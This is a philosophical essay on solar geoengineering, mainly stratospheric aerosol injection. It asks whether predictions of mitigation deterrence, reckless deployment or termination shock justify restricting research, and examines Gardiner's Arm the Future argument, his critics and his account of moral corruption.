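# Whether Others' Predicted Misuse of Knowledge Justifies Restricting Risky Research

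## Solar geoengineering and the argument from predicted misuse

The argument from predicted misuse holds that research should be restricted because of what politicians, companies, armies or the public will do with the resulting knowledge. It is separate from the worry that experiments could do harm directly, through a leak or an accident. Much of the philosophical discussion concerns solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space. Some people hold that scientists should not study it, or should study it only within tight limits, because governments would take the prospect of cheap cooling as a reason to cut emissions less, or would use the technology recklessly. Others answer that this suppresses information people have a right to, and leaves later generations without a defence against a climate emergency. People use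 the same reasoning to call for slowing research on the most capable AI systems, and for withholding AI models and findings from those who might misuse them.

In *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering* (2023), the philosopher Britta Clark traces the dispute to people's expectations of politics. People who assume the shift away from fossil fuels will come too slowly to prevent catastrophe tend to see the research as a workable way to limit the damage, while those who think a rapid and reasonably fair shift is still politically possible tend to see it as a tool for diverting time and money from safer solutions. Clark uses the term "Anticipated Future Wrongdoing" for arguments that oppose research based on such expectations.

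### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Solar geoengineering, which some scientists call solar radiation modification (SRM), covers several hypothetical techniques. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* explains that the most commonly proposed one is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would put reflective particles high in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Most computer simulations assume that sulfur dioxide gas would be released at high altitude and react in the air to form sulfuric acid, which would condense into tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back to space.

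Volcanoes do the same thing naturally. According to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by the middle of 1992 the global average temperature had fallen by 0.3 to 0.5°C. The haze from a single eruption clears within a year or two. According to the briefing's summary version, keeping the Earth about 1°C cooler would require roughly as much sulfur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released. This estimate is uncertain because recent estimates of the dose needed for a given amount of cooling differ by more than a factor of two, and a short volcanic pulse is an imperfect guide to the effects of a permanent layer of particles.

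Pinatubo is also why people think of SAI as fast. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so cutting emissions slows further warming but does little to lower temperatures for decades. Reflective particles begin to cool the surface within months, but developing the aircraft and infrastructure to deliver them might take a decade or more.

Estimates collected by the Royal Society put the cost of solar geoengineering, including development, at a few tens of billions of US dollars a year for each degree of cooling. These estimates are approximate and draw on some of the same literature. A rich country could pay that much without help from others, which is largely why the low cost both attracts supporters and alarms critics. The Royal Society expects governance, ethics and gaps in scientific understanding to matter more than money.

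SAI would mask warming without removing its cause. As long as emissions exceeded removals, carbon dioxide would keep accumulating, the oceans would keep acidifying as they absorbed part of it, and the yearly dose of particles would have to grow to hold the temperature steady. Rainfall would not return to its old pattern, and its global average would decrease by more than if lower greenhouse gas concentrations had produced the same cooling. The particles would also speed up reactions that destroy ozone. The Royal Society judges that a well-informed, globally coordinated deployment could lessen many of the harms of climate change, including sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. Some regions might still be worse off, and scientists cannot yet tell which.

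The particles last about a year, while carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, so stopping the injections suddenly would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. The climate would return to something close to its unmasked state within one or two decades. If SAI were holding warming to 1.5°C when greenhouse gases alone would cause 3°C, stopping would bring on most of the other 1.5°C in that time. By comparison, the warming of about 1.24°C between pre-industrial times and the decade from 2015 to 2024 took more than a century. Ecosystems that cannot adapt quickly would very likely suffer badly. A gradual phase-out would soften the shock, but somebody would have to keep the programme running until the phase-out was safe. The Royal Society warns that even a programme to reduce the peak of a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C might last more than a hundred years.

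### From computer models to deployment

"Research" covers very different activities. In *Solar radiation modification*, an October 2026 blog post for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, McKinnon separates desk-based modelling, indoor experiments, outdoor experiments at different scales, and intentional deployment. A modelling study adds an imaginary layer of particles to the kind of climate model used for ordinary warming projections. Laboratory work puts nothing into the open air. A small outdoor experiment might release some kilograms of sulfur dioxide to observe processes that the models represent badly. Pinatubo released more than ten billion kilograms. The Royal Society finds that the outdoor tests so far appear to have had negligible environmental effects. Deployment would release millions of tonnes every year.

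These differences of scale matter less to the argument from predicted misuse than one might expect. A critic can object even to a simulation, which harms nobody while it runs, because the objection concerns what other people will do after reading the results.

Instruments could detect the particles released in a solar geoengineering test within days and their effect on the planet's energy balance after about a year, but confidently detecting a change in surface temperature might take decades because the climate varies so much by itself. A test meant to measure surface cooling would therefore have to be so large and long that outsiders could hardly tell it from deployment.

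### Research in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the UK was the world's biggest public funder of solar geoengineering research, according to McKinnon. Around the end of September its government published a formal view: it does not support deployment and has no plans for it, but it remains committed to "responsible research" into the risks and impacts. Its position had changed little since late 2025. Mathiesen (2025) reported in *UK 'not in favor' of dimming the sun* that the government had then told parliament it was not in favour of the technology, given the uncertain risks, but was open to a debate on regulation.

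Two main programmes distribute the public money. The larger, run by the British state research funder the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a budget of £56.8 million and aims to find out whether cooling methods could ever be feasible, scalable, safe and governable, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). The smaller will spend £10.5 million over five years on modelling and laboratory work only, according to UKRI's *Research programme to model impact of solar radiation management*. McKinnon wrote in October that some small outdoor experiments in the UK were imminent. The Centre for Climate Repair (2025), a Cambridge group that pairs outdoor experiments with modelling, argues that such experiments help society make better-informed decisions, and that without research there may not be time to protect the Arctic.

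Private firms have moved faster than governments, at least in ambition. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, aims to be able to deploy by the end of the decade, and the US company Make Sunsets had carried out small releases in Mexico by 2023. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had campaigned for a non-use agreement. Joshua Elliott, chief scientist at Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit behind the summit, told Heatmap that the existing approach could no longer lead to a safe climate, and called the second election of Donald Trump a nail in the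 coffin.

Supporters and critics of solar geoengineering research both argue from how they expect governments to fail. Supporters expect governments to cut emissions too little, and some of them conclude that scientists should prepare solar geoengineering as a last resort for later generations. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls this the Arm the Future argument. Critics expect the same governments to handle the technology badly.

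### The responses critics predict

The oldest worry is that the prospect of geoengineering will weaken mitigation, meaning the reduction of greenhouse gas emissions. This effect is called mitigation deterrence or moral hazard. A government that believes it has a cheap fallback may be more willing to delay, and industries that profit from fossil fuels have an obvious reason to promote the idea. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist interviewed in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), says that geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people typically saw it as a way to deter mitigation. Promising model results might be enough to have this effect, even if nobody ever releases a particle, so the worry applies even to desk-based research. Weaker mitigation would also worsen the other dangers, since higher emissions would require larger injections and make a sudden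 stop more damaging.

Critics also predict that whoever deploys SRM will do so too early or in their own interest. A government under pressure after a run of deadly heatwaves might start before anyone understood the regional effects, or choose the pattern of cooling that suits its own territory. Climate models suggest that injecting particles in only one hemisphere, or just near the equator, could cause large changes in tropical rainfall, so cooling one country might harm people on another continent. No binding international agreement specifically governs SRM research or deployment.

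Some suggestive evidence supports this forecast. In *Planetary Power*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Lazard (2026) describes states and private companies as increasingly pursuing these technologies for a strategic edge. ARIA funded three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts, practitioners and civil society figures played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines. The players failed to agree on a framework for governing SAI in any of the three. Strategic competition and sovereignty drove the talks more than climate did, and players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. A role-play with 35 people shows what informed people expect of governments, but it cannot establish what real governments would do.

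The prediction of abrupt termination concerns the people who inherit a running programme. Over many decades, a war, an economic collapse or a hostile new government could stop the injections. The harm would grow with the amount of warming the particles had been offsetting, so the worst case is a long deployment alongside weak mitigation.

Finally, states might use the technology as a weapon or a threat. A 1977 treaty, the ENMOD convention, prohibits hostile modification of the environment, but the Royal Society notes that the prohibition would not apply to SRM intended to reduce climate harm, and a state that wanted to coerce others could describe its programme that way. Nobody could aim such a weapon precisely today, because the regional effects are so hard to predict. Suspicion between states may be a more immediate danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate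 cooling approaches* (2026) describes four imagined futures in a planning exercise set in 2036. In one of them, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody has a way to check.

### The argument in five premises

Critics seldom state their reasoning in full, and they differ over which response they fear most, but their arguments share a common form. They conclude that someone should restrict the research, where restriction means any deliberate limit, including a scientist's personal refusal to do it, a denial of funds, delay, secrecy, a moratorium or a legal ban. The argument needs all five of the following premises, so a defender of the research has to defeat only one.

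1. *Research makes a certain response by others more likely.* This is a claim about cause and effect, and it compares two worlds, one with the research and one without. A politician who would neglect mitigation in either world gives the premise no support. Its truth may also vary with the kind of research, since a modelling paper and an outdoor test need not affect policymakers equally.

2. *That response would be wrong or harmful.* The two words come apart. A government could deploy SAI in good faith and do great damage, or impose it on its neighbours without consent and happen to benefit them. The premise therefore needs some standard for judging the response, such as what a country owes to others or to people not yet born.

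3. *The expected harm of the response exceeds the good the research would do.* Suppose that research raises the probability of the bad response from p₀ to p₁, that the response would do harm H, and that the research would otherwise bring an expected benefit B; the premise then requires that (p₁ − p₀) × H > B. The benefit includes the chance of discovering that SAI is too dangerous to use, as well as the chance of making it safer.

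4. *Others' predicted wrongdoing counts as a reason for those who would do or fund the research.* The first three premises describe consequences, and this one connects them to what a particular scientist or funder ought to do. Someone could accept all three and still say that the duty to behave better falls on the politicians, and that a scientist need not give up worthwhile work because of other people's faults.

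5. *The proposed restriction is an effective and permissible remedy.* To be effective, it has to lower the chance or the severity of the bad response, even though other countries and private firms may carry on with the work. To be permissible, it has to come from someone entitled to impose it, and it must not wrong the researchers it binds or the people it keeps in ignorance. A funder's refusal to pay for one outdoor test might meet both conditions where a worldwide ban on modelling would not, so the premise needs a separate answer for each restriction that someone proposes.

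## The case for research as preparation for a climate emergency

In 2006 solar geoengineering was a fringe subject among climate scientists. That year Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, published an essay calling for research into it. SRM360, a website about the technology, credits the essay with beginning to make the subject less marginal.

Crutzen's essay, *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), begins with a dilemma about air pollution. Burning fossil fuels releases sulfur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming. Pollution particles also cause more than 500,000 early deaths a year, according to a World Health Organization estimate he cites. Governments therefore have good reason to clean the air, but doing so speeds up warming. Crutzen thought that cutting greenhouse gas emissions was by far the best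 solution, but that governments would probably not do it. Stabilising carbon dioxide levels would require cutting emissions by 60 to 80%, and they had risen by 2% between 2001 and 2002. He called efforts to date "grossly unsuccessful", and the hope that cuts would make it unnecessary to inject sulfur into the stratosphere "a pious wish".

The scheme would put one to two million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere each year, at a cost of $25–50 billion, to replace the cooling lost as the air got cleaner. Crutzen wanted scientists to start with computer models and, depending on the results, move gradually to small atmospheric tests. He saw deployment as an escape route if, for instance, the world warmed by more than 2°C, but only if the benefits were proven to outweigh the harms. He also wrote that governments should not use the possibility of deployment to justify inadequate climate policies.

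Hamilton (2013) recalls that Crutzen received heavy criticism from fellow scientists, who feared that research alone would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt warned in BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur* that people who wanted to do nothing about greenhouse gases would seize on the idea.

### Gardiner's nine steps

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, takes Crutzen's reasoning as the main case for research and thinks it better than two simpler arguments. The first is that geoengineering is cheap, but the usual figures cover only the delivery of the particles, which is a little like choosing brain surgery because the scalpel is cheap. The second is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. However, research projects compete for money, and some knowledge is hardly worth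 having, such as Gardiner's example of a count of every blade of grass in the back gardens of Washington State. The threat of catastrophe, by contrast, would be a reason to put this research ahead of other research. Gardiner sets out the Arm the Future argument in nine steps.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change. | Moral, but dependent on facts about the alternatives |
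| 2 | Countries have made little progress on this in the past fifteen years or so. | Factual |
| 3 | There is little reason to expect better in the near future. | Factual (a forecast) |
| 4 | Without very substantial progress soon, people may at some point, probably fifty or more years ahead, have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. | Factual (a forecast) |
| 5 | Both options are bad. | Moral |
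| 6 | Geoengineering is less bad. | Moral, but dependent on facts about the effects of each |
| 7 | So people who have to choose between the two should choose geoengineering. | Moral, inferred from steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Unless serious research starts soon, they will not be in a position to choose it. | Factual |
| 9 | So serious research should start now. | Moral (the conclusion) |

Gardiner largely accepts the first three steps. Global emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005, and US emissions by just over 20%. He objects to later parts of the argument, partly on logical grounds. Someone could accept steps 1 to 8 and still deny that anybody alive today has to do the research, because none of those steps implies that present people must give later people every option that might one day be the right one.

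In *The case for climate engineering research* (2011), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed to make such unstated assumptions explicit, without endorsing or rejecting them, to determine which objections undermine the argument. Betz and Cacean's *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (2012), a longer study that began as a report for the German research ministry, maps the whole debate in this way. In its reconstruction, the supposed duty to do research rests on three theses: that the technology should be ready for use at some future time, that the side effects of research are negligible compared with the value of having it ready, and that no better way of getting it ready exists than immediate research. Together they are enough to establish the duty, but if any one of them is false, there is no duty to research the technology for the sake of having it ready.

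### Whether this is the emergency to plan for

Step 4 concerns one possible future. Gardiner objects that almost any policy would be the lesser evil in some imaginable situation, so supporters need to show that this future is reasonably likely, leaves only two options, and is the emergency most relevant to present decisions.

Supporters of the research may not mainly have an emergency in mind. Hamilton (2012), in *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering*, separates three justifications for it: it could buy time, it could prepare for an emergency, and geoengineering might be the cheapest option. The Royal Society's 2009 report relied mainly on buying time. A programme to buy time would start before any catastrophe and might run for a century, so its supporters cannot defend it as a last resort. They may have other good arguments. Gardiner grants, for example, that such a programme might put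 more of the risk on people now alive than on their descendants, which would make it less selfish.

Gardiner also points out that step 4 treats the chance of an emergency as if research could not affect it. If research led governments to cut emissions less or adapt less, it would help cause the emergency that was supposed to justify it. This applies the argument from predicted misuse to the best-known argument for research. A supporter could admit the danger and reply that being unprepared would be worse. Gardiner thinks this version is probably more promising, but still open to the objection that people today have better options.

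In *The Detailed Structure of the Sub-debates*, Betz and Cacean suggest three ways in which geoengineering research could undermine efforts to cut emissions. Research money could strengthen lobbies that oppose the cuts, hype could weaken the will to pay for them, and geoengineering could draw money and attention away from them. Betz and Cacean also record the replies that nobody knows how large this effect is and that research and mitigation can go on side by side, and they leave the question open. If the effect is large, the thesis that research has negligible side effects is false, and the argument for a duty to do research, which depends on that thesis, fails too.

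This objection is weaker if the emergency comes from bad luck. Betz and Cacean cite the geoengineering researcher David Keith and colleagues for the point that even ambitious emissions cuts might not keep warming below 2°C, because the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected. Supporters who have this case in mind do not need steps 2 and 3, because they can expect governments to behave well and still want a fallback. This seems a better starting point than Crutzen's, although the emergency is less certain.

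### Other ways to prepare

Even a likely emergency would not show that research is the best preparation. Gardiner compares an emergency to a small child drowning in a pond. A passer-by who could easily reach the child should not stop to wonder how the child got there or whose job the rescue is. But people who only expect that a child might fall in one day have time to build a wall. Gardiner thinks this is our position today. We could, for example, fund a huge programme to make clean energy very cheap by 2030. If an emergency came anyway, a "Strategic Solar Panel Reserve" would allow a rapid switch away from fossil fuels, and a strong international programme could support the victims and resettle refugees. These measures avoid the moral objections to geoengineering that supporters of step 5 concede.

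Gardiner's examples would help in different ways, however. Cheap clean energy would make the emergency less likely. A stock of solar panels would help much less once the emergency had begun, because emissions cuts act far more slowly than reflective particles. Aid for refugees would save lives whether or not anyone cooled the planet, but it could not stop an ice sheet from collapsing. The examples therefore don't show that something else could replace geoengineering in a sudden crisis. They do show that research has serious competitors for public money, and that steps 1 to 8 don't indicate how much of it research should get. Betz and Cacean remark that participants in the debate hardly discuss alternatives to immediate research, though every argument for the research assumes that no better alternative exists.

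Gardiner finds it oddly selective to defend research on the grounds that the alternatives are politically hopeless. If governments will not cut emissions, adapt, develop clean energy or compensate anyone, it is hard to see why they would run a moderate and responsible research programme. One possible answer is that research costs far less. The budget of Britain's larger programme is trivial beside the cost of replacing a country's energy system, and a government might well pay for the research but not the replacement. That answer works for research, but it gives no grounds for expecting the same government to manage deployment well over many decades.

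### What the responsible generation owes

Supporters often say "we" when they describe the choice in step 7, but Gardiner points out that the people who would face it are probably not the people now failing to cut emissions. The argument makes it sound as if the present generation's only duty were to help its successors pick the best kind of geoengineering, even though its own conduct would have put them in that position.

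People do not usually think that someone who has wrongly put others in danger has done enough by offering them an unpleasant way out. Gardiner thinks such a person owes them help in finding something better, and compensation if the way out is costly or harmful. For the present generation, this could mean setting up a very large compensation fund, or an assistance and refugee programme that amounts to a global safety net. It could also mean accepting graver risks, even trying geoengineering on itself, to prevent a catastrophe later. A person owes more if their failure is calculated. Gardiner imagines a parent who lets a daughter climb into a pond. When she starts to drown, the parent only watches, to avoid getting muddy shoes, knowing that an elderly stranger much further away will jump in and risk a heart attack.

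All this seems right, but it is not an objection to research. Meeting a small part of a large obligation does not discharge the rest, but that part is still owed. Betz and Cacean anticipate an argument that geoengineering might count as a form of compensation, in which case doing nothing would be wrong. The danger is that people would treat research as meeting the whole obligation. This is one reason Gardiner suspects moral corruption, the bending of moral reasoning to suit the reasoner's own interests.

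Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, adds that the people who do the research may not share the guilt. Freiman sees nothing blameworthy in a scientist campaigning for emissions cuts, foreseeing that the campaign will probably fail, and working on a backup plan in the meantime. Gardiner's "we" covers a whole generation, and the people in it who owe the most are not generally the ones who would run the models.

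Gardiner (2013) later applied similar reasoning to poor countries that might ask for geoengineering themselves. *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* considers the claim that nobody could refuse a country such as the Maldives if it wanted to deploy the technology to survive. Gardiner replies that the circumstances in which deployment would happen matter, as well as the conditions that would justify it. He finds it morally horrifying to push vulnerable people until they feel they must accept subjugation to those who made them desperate, so the wrong he describes again lies mainly in causing the desperation.

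### Whether geoengineering would be the lesser evil

Gardiner complains that supporters often assert step 6 in a sentence or two, ranking two options they have hardly described. Betz and Cacean supply the missing reasoning. They assume that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. They then apply a precautionary rule that when a decision could end in catastrophe, one should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. By this rule, geoengineering is the lesser evil if its worst possible outcome is clearly less severe than the worst that could happen without it.

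The familiar objections that SAI would harm some people or have unwelcome side effects do not defeat step 6, because step 5 already grants that SAI is a bad option. A critic needs to claim that SAI could make the very worst effects of climate change even worse. Termination shock is a plausible way for this to happen. Gardiner notes that if the particles had been hiding a great deal of warming, stopping would probably do more damage than the original warming, because the change would come so fast. Crutzen's assurance that a programme could stop at short notice is comforting only while the particles are hiding little warming.

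Research may or may not find ways to rule out such outcomes. Betz and Cacean cite the climate scientist Alan Robock's view that only a field test large enough to count as deployment could show whether the methods work reliably. If he is right, a government could not know before deployment that geoengineering was the lesser evil, however much research it had funded.

Freiman defends the narrower claim that people ought to geoengineer if they must choose between catastrophic environmental harm and a less harmful form of geoengineering. This is essentially step 7, and it leaves open whether anyone will face that choice and whether geoengineering would in fact be less harmful. Freiman does argue that the mere possibility of unforeseen long-term harm would not rule out geoengineering, because climate change threatens unforeseen harm too.

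Justice matters as well as harm. Svoboda (2017) argues in *The Ethics of Climate Engineering* that when many people are already failing to do their part, justice requires a policy to be politically feasible, likely to be effective and morally permissible. With SAI, these conditions are in tension. A country could avoid long negotiations by acting alone, but it would then exclude others with a legitimate claim to take part in the decision. Svoboda thinks some uses of SAI could still meet all three conditions alongside mitigation and adaptation.

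### The Survival Argument and the unthinkable

Gardiner doubts that being the lesser evil is enough, and illustrates this with a parody he calls the Survival Argument. If countries do not cut emissions soon, the world may fall into chaos, and a family may have to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Fighting is less bad, so the family should fight if it faces that choice. It cannot fight unless it prepares, so it should begin serious preparations now. Gardiner asks whether the family should therefore arm itself, build a fortified camp and take its children out of school to train them in combat. He thinks the family would be unacceptably evading its responsibilities if it devoted itself to this plan today, and he suspects that the Arm the Future argument has the same flaw.

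The parody is persuasive largely because of the scale of the family's preparations. The same reasoning would support keeping some tinned food in the cellar, which few people would call an evasion. Geoengineering research at its present size is closer to the tinned food than to the camp. The family is also preparing to save only itself, whereas a cooling programme could at least aim to help people everywhere. Gardiner's example is a good objection to organising climate policy around geoengineering, but a much weaker one to a modest programme alongside emissions cuts.

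Gardiner also draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who suggested that a decent person will not even consider certain actions. Someone might take this view of planning for a disaster that their own future wrongdoing would cause. On this view, people should put all their effort into cutting emissions as long as they still can, and it would be dishonourable to treat their own failure as a fact to plan around. Unlike most worries about lesser evils, this one applies directly to research, including computer modelling.

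Freiman is unpersuaded, because deciding not to geoengineer also carries risks, and people need to know what those risks are. Gardiner acknowledges that Williams himself accepted that people must sometimes do what is normally unthinkable. The idea also fits individuals better than societies. A person who says "I shall probably break my promise, so I had better prepare an excuse" is treating their own free choice as something to predict, whereas a scientist who expects coal burning to continue is predicting what other people will do.

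### Evils that mar a life

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose between saving one of her two children and losing both. She saves her son and gives up her daughter, and years later she kills herself because she can't live with the decision. Many readers think Sophie wrongly blames herself for a choice that others forced on her. Gardiner describes another reading, in which her decision was defensible and she bears no responsibility for the situation, but she is still right to feel that the choice has damaged her life morally. He calls this a marring evil, meaning a justified choice of the lesser evil in a tragic situation that still supports a serious negative judgement of the chooser's life as a whole.

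Geoengineering could be like this if it harmed people whom climate change would have spared. Those who deployed it would save many lives but would themselves injure innocent people. Gardiner adds that forcing others to make such a choice may be a special kind of wrong, worse than leaving them with ordinary bad options. The present generation might do this to a later one.

The main way to avoid that wrong would be to cut emissions. Preventing research seems a poor way to avoid it. A critic could argue that people who have no means of cooling the planet cannot be marred by using it, but few people facing a catastrophe would be grateful that their ancestors had left them helpless to spare them a guilty conscience.

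In *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, the philosopher Toby Svoboda (2015) examines a stronger claim, that an emergency could be a genuine moral dilemma in which every option, including the best one, is wrong. He raises two main difficulties. The claim conflicts with the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. It also leaves people without guidance when they most need it, because if every option is forbidden, even the least harmful one cannot be morally required.

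A defender could answer that people sometimes create their own dilemmas, as when someone promises to be in two places at once. Svoboda replies that this would not fit most climate emergencies, because most of the people facing them would not have caused them. A later generation would not have chosen today's emissions, and a small island state that deployed SAI to stay above water would have emitted very little.

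Svoboda nonetheless agrees with Gardiner that something would be wrong with a "Satisfied Geoengineer" who deployed the technology, caused a drought and felt fine about it because no better option had existed. He explains this with Williams's notion of agent-regret, the regret people rightly feel about what they themselves have done, even when they are not to blame. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road should feel worse than a bystander does. Similarly, even if people were right to deploy SAI, they should regret the harm they caused and the failures that made deployment necessary.

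The two philosophers may disagree less than this suggests. Gardiner defines a marring evil as involving a justified choice, so the definition does not imply that deployment would be forbidden. They still differ on whether such a choice can stain a life or only calls for regret, but step 7 is compatible with either answer. Freiman also quotes the philosopher Christopher Preston, who suggests that the failure to cut emissions has already done the moral damage, and that geoengineering might be an attempt to make amends.

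### Which doubts reach the research

Most of these objections to steps 5 to 7 concern whether the technology should be ready for deployment, so someone could accept them and still support research for another purpose. Betz and Cacean mention several such purposes, such as exposing the dangers so that no government deploys the technology in haste, or revealing its limits so that governments do not neglect mitigation. They caution that both depend on the assumption that people currently underestimate the risks. Gardiner doubts that unfavourable results would overcome the political forces behind geoengineering.

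Research meant as preparation for an emergency still faces difficulties. Betz and Cacean conclude that any case for research must show that its side effects are negligible and that nothing else would serve the purpose better. The strongest objections to research are therefore the more mundane ones: that it may weaken mitigation, that large projects build institutional momentum towards deployment, and that the money could do more good elsewhere.

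Step 8 looks stronger now than when Gardiner wrote in 2010. Crutzen told BioEd Online that the idea would need twenty years of intensive international research before anyone could use it. Gardiner thought the emergency was probably forty or more years away, in 2050 or later. On those figures, research could have waited until about 2030, and the economist Thomas Schelling warned that technical progress might make such early preparation worthless. By late 2026, most of that spare time has passed. But both figures are rough guesses, and an emergency could come sooner, later or not at all.

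Steps 1, 5 and 7 hold up. Steps 2 and 3 correctly describe what worried Crutzen, although an unexpectedly sensitive climate could cause an emergency without them. Step 4 holds up only as a possibility, which research itself might make more likely. Step 6 is unproven, which supporters can fairly call a reason to investigate it. Step 9 does not follow as stated. The steps that hold up support the weaker conclusion that people have a reason to do some research alongside emissions cuts, provided that the research does not weaken those cuts by more than the preparation is worth.

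## Moral corruption and arguments that suit those who make them

Apart from any fault in its steps, Gardiner also distrusts the nine-step argument because he thinks the people who hear it, especially those in rich countries, have a strong motive to be convinced. He traces that motive to the same features of climate change that have made it hard for governments to act.

### The perfect moral storm

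In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) argues that three separate problems converge in climate change and make it hard for people to behave ethically, even when they know roughly what they ought to do. He borrows the image in the title from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat that met three bad storms at once.

The global problem arises because greenhouse gases from any country affect the climate everywhere. Each country would rather all of them cut emissions than none, but each does better for itself by not cutting, whatever the others do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma or, where a shared resource is at stake, a tragedy of the commons. The usual remedy is for everyone to agree on penalties for cheating, but no world authority exists to enforce them. Inequality makes the problem worse, because rich countries have caused most of the emissions, while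 poor countries are more vulnerable to the effects and badly placed to hold the rich to account.

Gardiner thinks the intergenerational problem is more serious. He cites an estimate by the climate scientist David Archer that 17 to 33% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years, and 7% after a hundred thousand. People alive now therefore get the cheap energy, while most of the harm falls on people not yet born. To isolate the problem, Gardiner imagines generations that never overlap. Almost every generation would rather that all of them limited pollution than that none did, but each does better by polluting once it has the power to decide. The first generation does not even share this preference, because nobody polluted before it and it gains nothing if later generations limit their pollution. Later generations cannot punish it or offer it anything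 in return, so agreed penalties cannot solve the problem. Gardiner calls this temptation intergenerational buck-passing.

The theoretical problem is that philosophers lack good theories of many important matters here, including what people owe to future generations, how to act under scientific uncertainty, and how to value animals and the rest of nature. A weak argument is harder to expose when nobody agrees on the standard for judging it. Affluent people have a strong incentive to carry on as they are, their victims cannot answer back, and the subject is confusing enough to make poor excuses look respectable.

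### What moral corruption is

Gardiner's short definition of moral corruption, as moral reasoning bent to suit the reasoner, doesn't explain how the reasoning gets bent. *Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (Di Paola 2013), a critical commentary, quotes a fuller definition, which Gardiner adapted from Kant in his 2011 book. On this definition, moral corruption is a tendency to rationalise that casts doubt on whether moral claims are valid or strict. We cast this doubt by trying to pervert the claims' status and substance so that they suit our wishes better, and in the process we destroy whatever made us respect them.

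Gardiner's main example comes from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will provide for his stepmother and half-sisters. His wife, Fanny, then persuades him that half-sisters hardly count as family and that he owes more to his own son. John comes to believe, on what look like moral grounds, that his promise required very little of him, and he never decides to break it.

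Gardiner lists eight strategies that can aid corruption: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. Selective attention interests him most, and he suspects scholars of it as well as politicians. Theorists usually describe climate change as a conflict between countries, each looking after its present and future citizens. This description suits the present generation because it leaves out the conflict between generations.

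Mitigation deterrence, which is easily confused with moral corruption, is a change in behaviour and need not involve bad reasoning. The climate economist Gernot Wagner, in an excerpt from *Geoengineering*, compares it to the effect of seat belts. A driver who goes a little faster because the belt has made speed less dangerous may be acting sensibly. Corruption can also occur without deterrence, since a government that was never going to cut emissions might use research as its excuse. An experiment can measure whether people who hear about geoengineering give less money to cut emissions, but it would not show whether they had reasoned honestly.

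A hypocrite fails to live by a standard he professes but leaves the standard itself intact. A minister who praises emissions cuts while approving coal mines is a hypocrite. His understanding is corrupt, in the sense of Gardiner's longer definition, only if he comes to believe that paying for some research is all he owes to posterity. Ordinary bias differs from corruption because it can distort beliefs that have no moral content and can work against a person's interests. For example, people tend to prefer the status quo when the drawbacks of change are vivid and those of inaction are vague. Liars know that what they say is false, whereas Gardiner stresses that a generation can exploit its successors without admitting it even to itself. In practice, lying and corruption often mix, because one person can sincerely adopt an excuse that began as another's lie.

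Di Paola objects to the definition's assumption that there is a clear moral demand, which people then distort. Unlike John Dashwood, who made a promise, individuals have promised nothing to distant generations. If theories of what we owe such people are as undeveloped as Gardiner says, someone who rejects demanding duties to them may simply disagree with him. Di Paola also complains that Gardiner's "we" covers too many kinds of agent, and argues that governments may be justified in putting their living citizens first.

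Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, answers that nearly all countries did promise to protect present and future generations when they ratified the United Nations climate convention. He adds that people can recognise a clear failure without a complete theory. Taking modest benefits for oneself while imposing very heavy burdens on everyone who comes later looks wrong on almost any view. This seems a good answer for emissions but a weaker one for research, because people disagree about whether studying geoengineering fails later generations or helps them, and no promise or obvious norm settles that.

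### The argument against research

Gardiner does not set out his suspicion of research as a formal argument, but it is possible to reconstruct one.

1. A modest research programme costs the present generation very little.
2. Supporting it allows that generation to feel that it has acted on behalf of its descendants.
3. People in that position would therefore tend to find the case for research attractive even if it were weak.
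4. So the appeal of the case is poor evidence of its merit, and people should examine it more carefully than they would an argument that asked more of them.

The claim about cost is true of research on the present scale, which requires nobody to drive less or pay more for heating. But doing nothing costs even less, so the claim does not distinguish research from doing nothing.

The claim that research would make people feel they had acted is plausible but harder to establish. Gardiner sees a precedent in climate diplomacy, where governments have hailed weak agreements as great achievements. The nine-step argument could encourage the same response, because it presents research as a way to help later generations if nobody cuts emissions. Wagner reports a well-known case in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, used geoengineering as a reason to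 avoid emissions cuts. Gingrich did this in a 2008 newspaper article, while Congress was debating a major climate bill. But Wagner remarks that this is exactly what Gingrich would say. The article shows that the excuse was available, but not whether it changed the mind of anyone who would otherwise have supported the bill.

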